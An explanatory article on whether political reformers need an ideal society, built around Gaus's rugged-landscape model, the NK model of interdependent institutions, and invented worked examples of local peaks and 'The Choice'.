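# Searching for better societies on a rugged landscape of possibilities

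## Why philosophers compare societies to mountains

Political philosophers disagree about whether reformers need a picture of the best possible society. Some think they do, because people who improve a society one step at a time may end up with one they never wanted. Others think reformers only need a way to tell better from worse. For roughly two decades, both sides have argued using the same image, in which possible societies are points on a landscape. A point's height represents how good that society is, and the distance between two points represents how much the societies differ. In 2016 the American philosopher Gerald Gaus turned the image into a formal model. Much of the dispute was then about the shape of the landscape, especially whether it has one peak or many.

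### A destination or a comparison

The dispute in its present form goes back to John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) divided thinking about justice into two parts. Ideal theory describes a perfectly just society, assuming that citizens comply with its principles and live in favourable economic and cultural conditions. Nonideal theory deals with societies where people break the rules or conditions are bad. Rawls thought that ideal theory had to come first because it gives reform its long-term goal. He later wrote in *The Law of Peoples* that "until the ideal is identified, non-ideal theory lacks an objective, an aim" (quoted in Carroll 2016, *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View*).

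On this view, philosophers first settle the principles of justice and look for the institutions that would best satisfy them. Rawls's principles were, roughly, that everyone has equal basic rights and duties and that inequalities must benefit the worst off. He named two economic systems that might satisfy them: liberal democratic socialism and "property-owning democracy", a market economy in which many people own capital. Reformers then look for a route from present institutions to the ones philosophers have identified.

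Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, rejected the first stage in a 2006 article and in his book *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He argued that reform doesn't require a theory of perfect justice, since two things can be compared without a third. A surveyor can find out whether Kilimanjaro or Mount McKinley is higher without knowing that Everest is higher than both. Sen also argued that such a theory isn't enough to guide reform. In another of his analogies, retold by openDemocracy, a person may think the *Mona Lisa* is the most perfect picture in the world and still have no view on whether a Picasso is better than a Van Gogh. Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, explains why the same holds for societies. A society can fall short of perfection in liberty, equality, welfare or security, and a description of the perfect society contains no rule for weighing one shortfall against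 another. Sen concluded that reformers should work directly on how to weigh these shortfalls.

Some of Sen's critics answered that ideal theorists seek general principles, so a comparison with particular mountains misses their purpose. Others said that thinking about perfection helps people build the scale on which they later compare real options. A. John Simmons, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, gave the answer that most shaped the later debate. In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), he complained that philosophers had repeated Rawls's distinction for decades with little serious attention to what it meant. He agreed with Rawls that nonideal theory should find a path to perfect justice, and that a mere gain in justice is not enough. In the mountain analogy, a climber who only walks uphill may wander, or may finish on a lower peak far from the highest one.

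Sen and Simmons were partly talking about different things. *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory* (Barrett 2026), a survey of the debate, separates the question of whether a picture of perfect justice gives people a benchmark for ranking societies from the question of whether it gives them a target for long-term reform. Sen's example of Kilimanjaro and McKinley is about the benchmark, and Simmons's climber is about the target. So someone could agree with Sen that any two societies can be ranked without an ideal, and still worry, like Simmons, that following a long series of correct rankings could lead to the wrong place.

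The worry is practical because the route to a better society may pass through a worse one. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) raises the case of a more just society that people could reach in the long run only by sacrificing one generation for later ones. Knowing that the eventual society would be more just than the current one isn't enough to decide whether to attempt the change.

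### One town's landscape

A social state is one possible arrangement of a society's institutions, rules and background conditions (Gaus's term is "social world"). For example, in a town where parking is free, buses are rare and the main road is narrow, the council can charge for parking, run frequent buses or widen the road, in any combination, which makes eight possible states. The values below are made up for illustration, and higher is better.

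| Parking | Buses | Main road | Value | Changes from today | Changes from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Rare | Narrow (today) | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Charged | Rare | Narrow | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Free | Frequent | Narrow | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Free | Rare | Wide | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Charged | Frequent | Narrow (the ideal) | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Charged | Rare | Wide | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Free | Frequent | Wide | 4 | 2 | 2 |
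| Charged | Frequent | Wide | 7 | 3 | 1 |

A state's height represents its value. The distance between two states is the number of things the council would have to change to move from one to the other. The ideal is the best state by the standard of whoever is judging, which here is the narrow road with frequent buses and a parking charge.

Each of the two measures in the ideal does harm without the other. If the council charges for parking while buses are rare, people with no other way to travel pay more or stay at home, and the value falls from 5 to 3. If it runs frequent buses while parking is free, most people keep driving, the town pays for empty seats, and the value falls to 4. These two states form a valley between today's arrangement and the ideal.

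Suppose the council makes one change at a time and accepts only changes that improve matters. Its only option is to widen the road, which raises the value to 6. After that, every further change makes things worse. The council has reached a local peak, a state better than every state one step away but not necessarily the best of all. It is also farther from the ideal, which was two changes away and is now three. The first step toward the ideal now lowers the value by at least two points, instead of one.

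The table also shows that a society nearer the ideal can be lower on the landscape than one farther away. The charge on its own is one change from the ideal and has the joint lowest value of the eight. The widened road on its own differs from the ideal in every respect but has the third highest. A reformer who judged progress by resemblance to the ideal would therefore prefer the charge, even though the road has the higher value.

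The valley disappears if each measure has the same effect whatever else the council does. In this version, a parking charge always adds one point, frequent buses add three, and a wide road takes one away. The best state is the same as before and still has a value of 9. The council can introduce the charge and the buses in either order, and each step is an improvement that also brings it closer to the ideal. It would get there by choosing the better option every time, even if it had never imagined the final result.

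Philosophers call a landscape of this second kind a Mount Fuji landscape, because Mount Fuji has a single smooth cone. Carroll contrasts it with a Mount Everest landscape, which has one highest summit and possibly many lesser ones around it. On a Mount Fuji landscape, Sen is right about reform as well as comparison, since anyone who can tell which way is up will reach the top. On a landscape with many peaks, Simmons has a case. The council in the table would have good reason to want to know about the state worth 9 before spending money on the road.

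It would also have to believe the figure. The 9 is a forecast, because nobody in the town has lived with frequent buses and a parking charge together. The gain from a wider road is much easier to judge. Gaus called this conflict between a local improvement and a move toward a less certain ideal "The Choice".

### From a metaphor to a model

Gaus (1952–2020) taught at the University of Arizona and was the founding editor of the journal *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), he asked how free and equal people with irreconcilable views of justice might still share a moral life. Political philosophers had spent some forty years producing theories of the perfectly just society, and he thought this work had to change if they were to take that disagreement seriously. The book also found readers outside philosophy. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, published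 an essay on it that mentioned voters in the 2016 American presidential election who measured both main candidates against a perfect order and saw little moral difference between them. The essay's author concluded from Gaus's book that theories of a perfect society can blind people to the value of what they already have.

Sen and Simmons had used mountains as a figure of speech. To test Simmons's claim, Gaus needed to say what it means for one possible society to be near another. Possible societies have no natural positions on a map, unlike real hills, whose latitude and longitude can be found without measuring their height.

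Gaus began from an "evaluative perspective", one observer's whole way of describing, comparing and valuing social states. Wiens counts seven parts in it, which Gaus grouped into five. The observer holds some standards of justice and a rule for weighing them. The observer also picks out the features of a society that matter to those standards, such as who has which rights or how income reaches people, and predicts how those features would work in combination. For example, Wiens describes a society with equal incomes where the state assigns occupations by force. To value it, the observer must first estimate how much force the assignments would take and how well people would live under them. The observer then applies the weighted standards to the predicted results to get a justice score, which is the state's height on the landscape.

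The observer uses the same list of features to judge the distance between states, without judging how good they are. The observer compares states three at a time. For instance, an economy of unregulated markets is more like an economy of markets with redistributive taxes than it is like central planning. With enough of these judgements, the observer can order all the states by similarity and then put numbers on the gaps between them. Gaus thought a single line of similarity was enough for his purposes, so his landscape has only one horizontal dimension.

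Gaus set out two conditions that a theory of the ideal must meet if reformers are to need it. The Social Realizations Condition is that the theory must let them rank social states by how just each would be in operation. The Orientation Condition is that the overall judgement of a state must depend partly on how close its features, rather than its score, are to the ideal's. Sen's approach needs only the ranking. A council that hesitated to widen its road because that would lead away from the ideal would be applying the Orientation Condition as well.

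The model also defines "rugged" more exactly. A landscape is rugged, rather than smooth, when states with similar features often differ widely in value, which produces many local peaks. Wiens concludes that more ruggedness does not always strengthen Simmons's case, which the metaphor alone would not have suggested. If the smallest change can shift a society's value by any amount, a map of the landscape is useful only when it is perfectly accurate, and rough judgements about justice cannot guide even the next step. An ideal is therefore necessary as a guide only on moderately rugged ground, where people can judge nearby steps with some confidence but cannot trust those steps to lead to the summit. Ruggedness depends on how strongly institutions affect the way other institutions work. The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model, which he built for a different purpose, lets researchers vary that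 interdependence and count the peaks.

Wiens admires the model but has a reservation about it. Gaus takes the justice scores as given and studies how people might move among them, so the model leaves out the reasoning that justifies a score. In the town example, two councillors could agree about every effect of every measure and still disagree about whether the ideal deserves a 9, and the landscape would not help them settle it. The scores also have to be numbers on a common scale, which Wiens calls a strong assumption about how far standards of justice are measurable. Gaus told him that the mountain metaphor was only a starting point, and that philosophers could drop it once they had the model. Wiens accepted this up to a point, but he thought that formal models have the same kind of blind spot.

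The metaphor and the model cannot settle whether real societies are on a rugged landscape, or whether people there do better by aiming at an ideal than by dealing with the problem in front of them. Researchers have approached these factual questions in several ways. Mathematicians can work out how many peaks a landscape has once someone has specified how its features interact, and philosophers can check whether a conclusion about reform follows, but no proof establishes that an actual society fits the specification. Computer simulations can compare strategies fairly by sending thousands of simulated searchers across the same terrain, although the researcher designed that terrain. In controlled experiments, real people search for the solution to a problem whose best answer the experimenter already knows. This makes their errors measurable, but the problem is far simpler than a constitution.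 Data on existing institutions can show whether they depend on one another and which combinations occur together, but they don't cover societies that nobody has tried. Policy experiments come closest to the reformer's own position, because a government has changed something on purpose and observed the result. These experiments are usually limited to one region or a short period, and they seldom depart far from existing arrangements.

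## How interdependent institutions create many peaks

Biologists have compared evolution to climbing since 1932, when the geneticist Sewall Wright wrote that natural selection carries a species to the nearest peak, and that countless higher peaks might lie beyond the valleys. Kauffman and his colleagues built the NK model in the late 1980s to study how interactions between genes create such peaks. The mathematics isn't specific to genes, so the features can also be a society's institutions, and height can represent how good the society is instead of how well an organism reproduces.

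### Counting the peaks

In the NK model, N is the number of features. A society either has a feature or lacks it, so there are 2^N possible states. Every feature makes a contribution, c, and the value of a state is the average of the contributions:

V = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

K is the number of other features that affect each feature's contribution. If K is 2, the contribution of a country's courts might depend on whether the country has courts, a trained police force and a free press. Those three yes-or-no features have eight combinations, and the researcher draws a random number for each one. With twenty features, the researcher makes 160 draws, which determine the values of more than a million states.

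When K is 0, no feature affects another's contribution. This produces a Mount Fuji landscape, which has a single peak, as in the version of the town where each measure always had the same effect. A climber who corrects one feature at a time reaches the peak in at most N steps.

When K is N−1, every feature affects every contribution. Changing one feature replaces all N random numbers with fresh ones, so a state's value is independent of its neighbours' values. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (Nowak and Krug, 2015) derives the average number of peaks from this fact. A state is a peak if its value is higher than those of its N neighbours. Each of the N+1 values is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that a state is a peak is 1/(N+1). There are 2^N states, so the average number of peaks is 2^N/(N+1), which is 2 for three features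 and about 49,900 for twenty.

A little interdependence produces far fewer peaks. Suppose the institutions form a ring, and each contribution depends only on the institution itself and the next K along. For one common choice of random numbers, Nowak and Krug report that each added institution multiplies the expected number of peaks by about 1.13 when K is 1 and about 1.22 when K is 2. At those rates, twenty institutions would produce roughly 11 peaks when K is 1 and 56 when K is 2.

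The pattern of the connections matters as well as their number. Kauffman thought that the length of a climb was almost the same whether features interacted with their neighbours or with others at random. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues, 2017) shows that the pattern changes the number of peaks, even when K is large. The easiest pattern to analyse is separate blocks. If twenty institutions fall into four groups of five and interact only within their group, each group has 32/6 peaks on average, or about 5.3. Any peak of one group can occur with any peak of the others, so the whole society has about 809 peaks. But a government that knew which institutions belonged to each group could look for the best version of each group separately. It would have to compare 32 combinations for each of the four groups, or 128 in total,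 in a landscape of about a million states.

### A register, a bank and courts

Random numbers are enough to count peaks, but a concrete example better shows how a climb goes wrong. Suppose a country can have a land register, rural banks and local courts. A three-digit code records which of them it has, in that order.

| Code | Institutions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | None (today) | 50 |
| 100 | Register | 45 |
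| 010 | Banks | 55 |
| 001 | Courts | 48 |
| 110 | Register and banks | 52 |
| 101 | Register and courts | 60 |
| 011 | Banks and courts | 53 |
| 111 | All three (the ideal) | 100 |

The register's effect depends on the other two institutions. On its own it subtracts 5 points, because it stirs up disputes that nobody can settle. It subtracts 3 if the country already has banks, adds 12 if it has courts, and adds 47 if it has both, since banks can then lend against land that borrowers can prove they own, and courts can enforce the loans. Someone who added up each institution's effect on its own would predict a value of 48 for all three together, which is less than the country has today.

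From 000, the only improvement is to open banks, which raises the value to 55. The climb ends there because adding a register lowers the value to 52, adding courts lowers it to 53, and closing the banks returns it to 50. The country is on a local peak 45 points below the ideal. It can reach 111 without a loss only by introducing the register and the courts together.

In the town with the narrow road, the tempting improvement led away from the ideal. In this country, opening banks leads to a dead end even though it brings the country closer to the ideal, from three changes away to two. A reformer who checked both value and distance would therefore approve it. If the country began with courts alone, at a value of 48, its best first step would be to add a register, which raises the value to 60, and its next would be to add banks, which reaches the ideal. A climber who always takes the best single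 step reaches the ideal from every state except 000 and 010.

Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, describes the kind of interdependence that can create several peaks. If institutions affect only how much each reform helps or harms, and never whether it helps or harms, the landscape has a single peak. A landscape with several peaks must contain a pair of changes that each do harm alone but do good together, as the register and the courts do once the country has banks.

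Even such a pair doesn't guarantee a second peak, because a third change may open a way around the valley. A society could adopt a temporary institution, make the two difficult changes while it lasts, and then abolish it, with the value rising at every step. So an economist who finds that two institutions work well only together would still have to check the other institutions before concluding that the society is on a local peak.

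### Markets, bureaucracies and votes

Yes-or-no features are a crude description of a society. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, proposed a model in which a society chooses among three types of institution in each domain of life. For example, it can pick a firm to build roads by holding an auction (a market, M), having officials apply fixed criteria (a bureaucracy, B) or letting elected representatives vote (a democratic mechanism, D). With ten domains, there are 59,049 possible arrangements.

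In Page's example, the ideal arrangement is MMMBBBDDDD, with a value of 100. Arrangement x, MMMBBBDDMB, differs from the ideal in 2 domains and has a value of 80. Arrangement y, MMDMMMBBBB, differs in 8 domains but has a value of 90. As in the town, the arrangement nearer the ideal can have the lower value.

These figures are compatible with a landscape that has one peak. If a market in the ninth domain always lowered the score by 19 points, a bureaucracy there by 3, and every other departure from the ideal by 1, then x would score 80 and y would score 90, as in Page's example. A reformer could still start from either and reach the ideal by correcting one domain at a time. In that case, resemblance to the ideal would be a poor guide to value only because some domains matter more than others. The landscape can be rugged only if the best choice in one domain depends on the choices made in others,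 as it might if officials relied on information from a market in another domain.

Page measures the difficulty of a landscape by its step size, the largest number of features that must change together to escape a local peak. A Mount Fuji landscape has a step size of one. The country with the banks has a step size of two, because changing two institutions at once is enough to escape its only local peak below the ideal.

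Step size can be very different from K. For example, twenty districts might surround a lake, with a road from each to the next. A district scores one point if it drives on the same side as the next district clockwise, and a further 0.05 if it drives on the right. Each score depends on only one other district, so K is 1. If everyone drives on the left, the total is 20. If only some districts switch, at least two no longer match the next district, which lowers the total by at least two points, and driving on the right adds back at most 0.95. The total rises, to 21, only if all twenty switch at once, so the step size is 20.

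The reverse can happen too. Suppose there are twenty possible reforms, and each one in force contributes one point for every reform in force, including itself. Each contribution depends on all the other features, so K is 19. But adding a reform always raises the total, so there is only one peak and the step size is one.

With a larger step size, a society has more arrangements to consider before it can be sure of escaping. Page's model has about 3.5 billion arrangements when there are twenty domains, and each domain has two alternatives to its present institution. If the step size is two, reformers may have to consider any of 190 pairs of domains. There are four ways to change both domains in a pair, which makes 760 new arrangements. If the step size is four, there are 4,845 groups of four domains and sixteen ways to change each group, which makes 77,520. Reformers would also need to predict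 how well each arrangement would work, and the interactions that make the long jumps necessary also make their results harder to predict.

A government that kept its institutions as separate as possible would smooth the landscape, but it would also give up the gains that institutions produce in combination, which account for most of the 100 points in the example of the banks. Very dense interdependence also causes problems, because a change that helps one institution upsets many others. In the simulations in *Exploring Distributed Control with the NK Model* (2020), the peaks that searchers typically found began to get lower as K rose relative to N.

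### How long a climb can take

So far, every climber has reached some peak quickly, even if it was the wrong one. Kaznatcheev, then a computer scientist at McGill University, proved that this isn't guaranteed. Once K is 2 or more, some NK landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path, one change at a time, is exponentially long, meaning that its length multiplies with each added feature. If each added institution made the climb 50% longer, to use an invented figure, a climb with sixty institutions would take about 37 billion steps. A society that made one reform a day would need roughly 100 million years to reach even a local peak, although every reform would be an improvement.

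The proof starts from a puzzle that computer scientists already knew to be hard. The puzzle has a set of yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each of which earns points if at least one of two particular choices has the right setting. The player changes one choice at a time, and every move must raise the score. In some versions of the puzzle, every such sequence of moves is exponentially long. Kaznatcheev turned each condition into an extra feature on an NK landscape. The contribution of each extra feature depends on the feature itself and the two choices in its condition, so K need be no higher than 2. From a suitable starting point, every climb on the landscape then matches a sequence of moves in the puzzle.

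If a conjecture believed by most computer scientists is true, even planners who can take long leaps or accept temporary losses have no efficient procedure for finding a local peak on every landscape with K at 2. For K at 0 or 1, efficient methods can find even the ideal, but they require a complete table of how each feature contributes, which few reformers could hope to have.

Kaznatcheev also found slow climbs on landscapes with a single peak. On some of these, a climber who picks at random among the available improvements will almost certainly wander for a very long time. Yet from every state there is a short path to the summit that never goes down and changes only the features that differ from the summit's. Someone who knew those features could follow such a path by always choosing an improvement that brought the society nearer to the summit. In the dispute with Sen, Simmons's case for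 a distant target rested on the danger of stopping at a lower peak, but a target could also save time where no lower peak exists.

Some patterns of interdependence rule out such long climbs. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019), in *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, studied landscapes where features interact in pairs. If each feature has two options and the interactions form a tree, with no closed loops, the number of steps in any climb grows at most with the square of the number of features. The same limit holds if no feature interacts with more than two others. The districts around the lake meet the second condition, so their climbs are short, although they may end with everyone driving on the left. The limit no longer holds when features have three options, as in Page's model. A climb can then be exponentially long, even if each domain interacts only with the ones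 before and after it in a chain.

Researchers deliberately constructed all of these long climbs as worst cases. On a fully random landscape, climbs are very short. Nowak and Krug give an average of about 1.7 steps for a climber who always takes the best step available, however many features there are. A climber who picks improvements at random takes a number of steps close to the natural logarithm of N, or about three for twenty features. A society on a random landscape therefore soon runs out of improvements and may need a large coordinated change, while a society on a worst-case landscape can go on improving indefinitely, and its reformers have no reason to assume that existing arrangements are near a peak.

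### Landscapes that move

The values on a landscape may also change while a society is climbing it, and a change in one value can be enough to remove a local peak. Suppose that the invented country has banks but no register or courts, and that a new payment technology lets banks collect loans on registered land without going to court. This raises the value of 110 from 52 to 58 and leaves the other seven values unchanged. The country can now add a register, for a gain of 3 points, and then courts, for a gain of 42.

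People's judgements can have the same effect when nothing else has changed. Suppose lenders in the country with banks alone collect debts by threatening people, and citizens come to see this as a serious injustice. They now give 010 a value of 47 instead of 55, which moves the local peak from 010 to 000. A country at 010 can now improve by adding courts, and from there it can reach the ideal. But a country at 000, which could previously improve by adding banks, can no longer improve with any single change, because all three of its neighbours are now worse.

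A society's landscape can also change because of what other societies do. Suppose one country wants the same product standards as its neighbour, so that its firms can sell there, while the neighbour wants different standards to protect its own firms. The first country gains by switching whenever the standards differ, and the neighbour gains by switching whenever they match. Each switch benefits the country that makes it, but the two never settle on standards that both would keep.

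Kauffman and Johnsen (1991), in *Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos*, built this kind of dependence into the NK model to study species that evolve together. Each species climbs its own landscape, and its moves change the heights on its partners' landscapes. A new parameter, C, is the number of features in each partner that affect a given feature. In an example from the review *Models of Extinction*, a species has four partners and C is 1, so each of its genes depends on one gene in each partner. If the species were countries, how well a country's labour law works might depend on one law in each of four trading partners, so the law could become better or worse without any decision at home.

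The outcome depends on how strong the coupling is. *Introduction to the statistical theory of Darwinian evolution* describes a critical value of C. Below it, the species settle into a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing while the others stay as they are. Above it, one species' climb sets off changes in more than one other on average, so the changes keep spreading and none of the species ever settles. Biologists call this the Red Queen phase, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

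*Adaptation and Coevolution on an Emergent Global Competitive Landscape* (2007), which applies this model to competing firms, reports Kauffman's finding that players reach equilibrium sooner when their landscapes are more rugged (higher K), and later when they are more strongly coupled (higher C) or have more partners. On a rugged landscape the nearest peak is close, so a player makes only a few changes before it stops, which disturbs its partners less. The same local peaks that keep one society from its ideal can therefore give its neighbours a stable environment. *An NKCS Model of Bookchins Communalism* (2024), one of the rare applications to political arrangements, uses the model to study the American theorist Murray Bookchin's proposal for a confederation of self-governing communities. There too, stronger coupling typically lengthens the time to equilibrium.

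Players may not avoid the problem even if they consider everyone's interests. In *Decision Making on Fitness Landscapes*, Arthur and Sibani (2016) simulated an economy in which new products keep appearing and affect the fortunes of existing ones. In one version, decision makers judged each new product by its effect on the whole economy, as planners in a command economy might. Total fitness still fell at times, because the decision makers could foresee only the immediate effects of small changes. Arthur and Sibani conclude that a fixed landscape is realistic only for a single species in a constant environment, or as an approximation over a very short time.

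### What random landscapes leave open

The figure of 49,900 peaks for twenty institutions is an average over all the landscapes that a researcher could generate by drawing every value at random. An actual society has only one landscape, so the figure is not an estimate of how many peaks that society has. Even with three features, the average is two peaks, but a particular landscape can have anywhere from one to four.

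There is also no reason to think that the values of societies behave like independent random draws. Fitness values in biology, where the NK model began, don't behave this way. Hwang and colleagues cite several measurements of real fitness landscapes that were less rugged than the fully random model predicts. Versions with a lower K are less extreme, but they still require the researcher to choose a probability distribution, and Kaznatcheev found no sound empirical or theoretical basis for the usual choices. He avoided them by studying worst cases, which can show that a landscape with a very slow climb exists but not that any society is on one.

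Institutions are also partly the work of people who want them to function together. Legislators writing a banking law usually know what courts the country has, and may draft the law to work with those courts. Kaznatcheev raises a similar point about the immune system, whose cells mutate rapidly to find antibodies that fit an infection. Evolution may have shaped the landscape of possible antibodies so that good ones are easy to find, so quick success there is weak evidence about other landscapes. Deliberate design could make the landscape of institutions smoother than chance would, but it could also make it more rugged if people keep adapting new institutions to old ones until none can be changed on its own.

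The number of peaks also depends on what counts as a single step. If one act of parliament can create both a land register and courts, the country with banks is one step from the ideal and so is not on a local peak. A state that looks like a peak to one person may not look like one to someone who describes the options differently, and Lu Hong and Page based a theorem about diverse groups on this possibility. Valleys may also be less common than the mountain image suggests. Arthur and Sibani note that level ridges may connect the peaks on real landscapes. If the value of 110 were 55 instead of 52, the country with banks could add a register without loss and then move to the ideal.

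Only measurement could show which of these possibilities holds for a given society. Measurement is hard even for biologists, who can grow an organism with each combination of genes and see how well it reproduces. According to Kaznatcheev, the largest landscape biologists had fully measured as of 2013 covered six genes, or 64 combinations. To do the same for six institutions, researchers would need 64 societies alike in every other respect.

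## Gaus's argument against steering by an ideal

Nobody can set up 64 matching societies, so reformers have to predict how most arrangements would work. Gaus thought they could do this fairly well for small changes to their own society, and very badly for the large changes that most ideals would require. His argument against steering by an ideal combines this limit on prediction with the ruggedness of the landscape:

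1. Institutions affect how well other institutions work, so the landscape has many peaks.
2. On a landscape with many peaks, the best improvement within reach can lead away from the ideal.
3. People can reliably judge only the social states that are similar to their own.
4. Most proposed ideals are very different from any society that people know.
5. People who steer by an ideal will therefore sometimes have to give up an improvement they are fairly sure of for the sake of a state they know little about.
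6. They seldom know enough about that state to justify the loss.

Gaus called the conflict between a fairly sure improvement and a doubtful ideal The Choice. In a reply to critics in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*, he described it as an analytic result. He thought the conflict was all but inevitable given his assumptions, though critics could dispute those assumptions or deny that they fit real societies. He cited the fieldwork of the political economists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom as evidence that institutions depend on one another. They found that institutions consist of many rules, and that changing one rule can lead to a very different outcome.

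As Wiens reads *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, Gaus held that people who believe in an ideal must always put it ahead of local improvements, because describing the ideal would otherwise be pointless. Wiens found this hasty, since a picture of the ideal might show people what they lose by accepting a local improvement, and they could still decide to accept it. In his reply, Gaus made a weaker claim, that people who want significant guidance from an ideal must often, but not always, forgo local improvements for it.

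### The parts of a perspective

Wiens counts seven parts, and the table fills them in for a market socialist, the observer in Gaus's main example. Gaus counted five because he treated the weights, the predictions and the score as one "mapping function".

| Part of the perspective | The market socialist's version |
|---|---|
| Standards of justice | Self-government and a fair distribution of income |
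| Weights | How much self-government to give up for a fairer distribution |
| Relevant features | Who or what decides about public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs |
| Predictions | What happens if voters choose public goods while markets set incomes |
| Justice score | 50 for the present society, 100 for the ideal |
| Similarity ordering | Which societies are more like the ideal than the present one is |
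| Distance measure | How much more like the ideal they are |

An observer needs the first five parts to score states (Gaus's Social Realizations Condition). To take account of how close each state is to the ideal (his Orientation Condition), the observer needs the features, the ordering and the distances. Both tasks use the features, so if the market socialist decides that family law also matters to justice, both the heights and the distances on the landscape may change.

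For a similar reason, Gaus warned against treating the distances between societies as purely descriptive. Two observers can agree on every fact about two societies and still disagree about how similar the societies are, because their ideas of justice lead them to compare different features.

### Where reliable judgement stops

If economists predict that a higher minimum wage will sharply raise unemployment and it doesn't, they can correct their model. Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, points out that nobody can correct a model of a hypothetical arrangement this way. He also explains what Gaus called error inflation. A mistake about one institution causes mistakes about the institutions connected to it, and anyone who uses the faulty model to think about a still more distant society repeats all of those mistakes.

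As an invented example of how fast this could happen, suppose analysts have a 90% chance of correctly predicting the effect of any one reform, and the same chance of predicting how any two reforms affect each other. Two reforms require three predictions, and if the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 73%. Five reforms require fifteen predictions, and the chance falls to 21%. Ten require 55, and the chance falls to about 0.3%. Real forecasts might get worse more slowly than this, because a useful estimate doesn't require every prediction to be right and some errors cancel out.

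People's neighbourhood is the set of states they can judge with some reliability. Gaus thought that beyond it they face what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where they cannot assign useful probabilities to the outcomes.

Some philosophers have more faith in their descriptions of distant societies, and Gaus dismissed their confidence as "sheer delusion". In *Ideal Theory as Faith*, Jones (2022) tries to settle the disagreement with research on forecasting. He argues that principles for an ideal society must suit the conditions that people will face when they reach it, so anyone who defends the principles is also making a forecast. He says forecasting studies give no reason for confidence in predictions about society in the distant future. Barrett writes in his 2026 survey of the debate that the best forecasters can make some useful social and political predictions about five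 to ten years ahead, but do little better than chance much beyond that.

The forecasting studies test whether people can foresee what will happen. Someone defending an ideal also has to judge what would happen if a society adopted certain institutions, which could be easier or harder than forecasting. Experience with those institutions may matter more to this judgement than their similarity to the society's current ones. A country that relies on private health insurance can learn about a national health service from countries that have one, even if it would have to change a great deal to copy them. It would still have to predict how the service would work with its own taxes, courts and medical profession. Even so, a neighbourhood could include distant social states that other countries have tried and leave out nearby ones that nobody has.

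### A choice between 40 and 60

Gaus illustrated The Choice with a small version of Page's model of markets (M), bureaucracies (B) and democratic votes (D). It assigns one of these to each of four domains (public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs), so there are 81 possible societies. The present one is BMMM, where officials decide on public goods and markets decide the rest. The market socialist's ideal is DMDD, where people vote on everything except private goods.

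| State | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Score | Changes from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMBM | Officials | Market | Officials | Market | 60 | 3 |
| BMMM (today) | Officials | Market | Market | Market | 50 | 3 |
| DMMM | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 | 2 |
| DMBM | Vote | Market | Officials | Market | Unknown | 2 |
| DMDD (the ideal) | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 | 0 |

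A vote on public goods is part of the ideal, but on its own it lowers the score from 50 to 40. Many social democrats, including Rawls, believe that great wealth corrupts democracy. If markets still set incomes, rich people might control the supply of public goods even more than they do now. Putting officials in charge of incomes raises the score to 60 because it distributes income more justly. It does so even though it creates an expert elite with great power over the economy, which the market socialist sees as a move away from self-government.

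The society can therefore gain ten points by moving away from the ideal or lose ten by moving toward it. Suppose a society at DMMM either reaches the ideal, with probability p, or stays at 40 for good. Its expected score is then 100p + 40(1 − p), which is more than 60 only if p is above one third. This calculation ignores the time the society would spend at 40 even if it succeeded. It also requires a value for p, which on Gaus's account nobody can supply for a state so far from the present.

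The example depends heavily on how the market socialist orders the five states. From farthest to nearest to the ideal, the order is BMBM, BMMM, DMMM, DMBM, DMDD. But if distance is the number of institutions a society would have to change, BMBM and the present society are equally far from the ideal, since each differs from it in three domains. Moving to BMBM therefore counts as a move away from the ideal because of how the market socialist judges distance.

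The judgement is also a little odd, because giving officials control of incomes takes the society away from the ideal if officials also run public goods (BMMM to BMBM), but closer to it if voters choose the public goods (DMMM to DMBM). A market socialist could defend this on the grounds that powerful officials do less harm where voters control something else. Gaus left such reasons to each perspective and did not assess them.

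Gaus gave a second ordering, DMMM, BMMM, BMBM, DMBM, DMDD, in which The Choice disappears. The scores are the same, but BMBM is now closer to the ideal than the present society is, so reformers can gain ten points and approach the ideal in one step. Gaus used this to suggest that people who see a problem differently can sometimes help one another find a way forward. It also means that The Choice depends partly on how an observer groups societies, so two people who agreed about the justice of all five could disagree about whether any sacrifice was necessary.

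The conflict is weaker when distance is counted in changes, but it remains. Moving to BMBM gains ten points and leaves the society three changes from the ideal, while moving to DMMM loses ten points and leaves it two changes away. Reaching the ideal through BMBM therefore takes at least four changes, instead of three.

Gaus also scored only two of the eight societies that are one change away from the present one. Two of the others, BMDM and BMMD, introduce a vote on incomes or on jobs, so each has one more feature of the ideal than the present society. If BMDM scored 65, reformers would gain more by moving there than to BMBM, and they would also come closer to the ideal. The example therefore illustrates The Choice without showing that even this invented society faces it.

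Gaus defended the general claim by arguing that The Choice becomes "essentially certain" as a society's institutions become more numerous and more interdependent. The NK model supports this for random landscapes, which have many local peaks when K is high, but not necessarily for real societies.

### An ideal that changes on approach

If people know too little about DMBM to score it, they have even less reason to trust the score of 100 for DMDD, which is farther away. Gaus raised this problem himself. He thought a society that reached DMBM would almost certainly re-evaluate the ideal drastically, and might even find the new ideal in its "rear-view mirror".

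For example, suppose the society reaches DMBM, and some towns there experiment with voting on how to allocate jobs. The results are poor, and the market socialists lower their estimate for DMDD from 100 to 55. BMBM, which they passed over earlier, still has a score of 60. They have lived through the drop to 40 to reach a society they now think is worse than one they could have had at the start.

In this case people revise the ideal because they have learned how institutions work. Barrett notes that the ideal can also move because the landscape itself shifts, for instance when technology or the climate changes.

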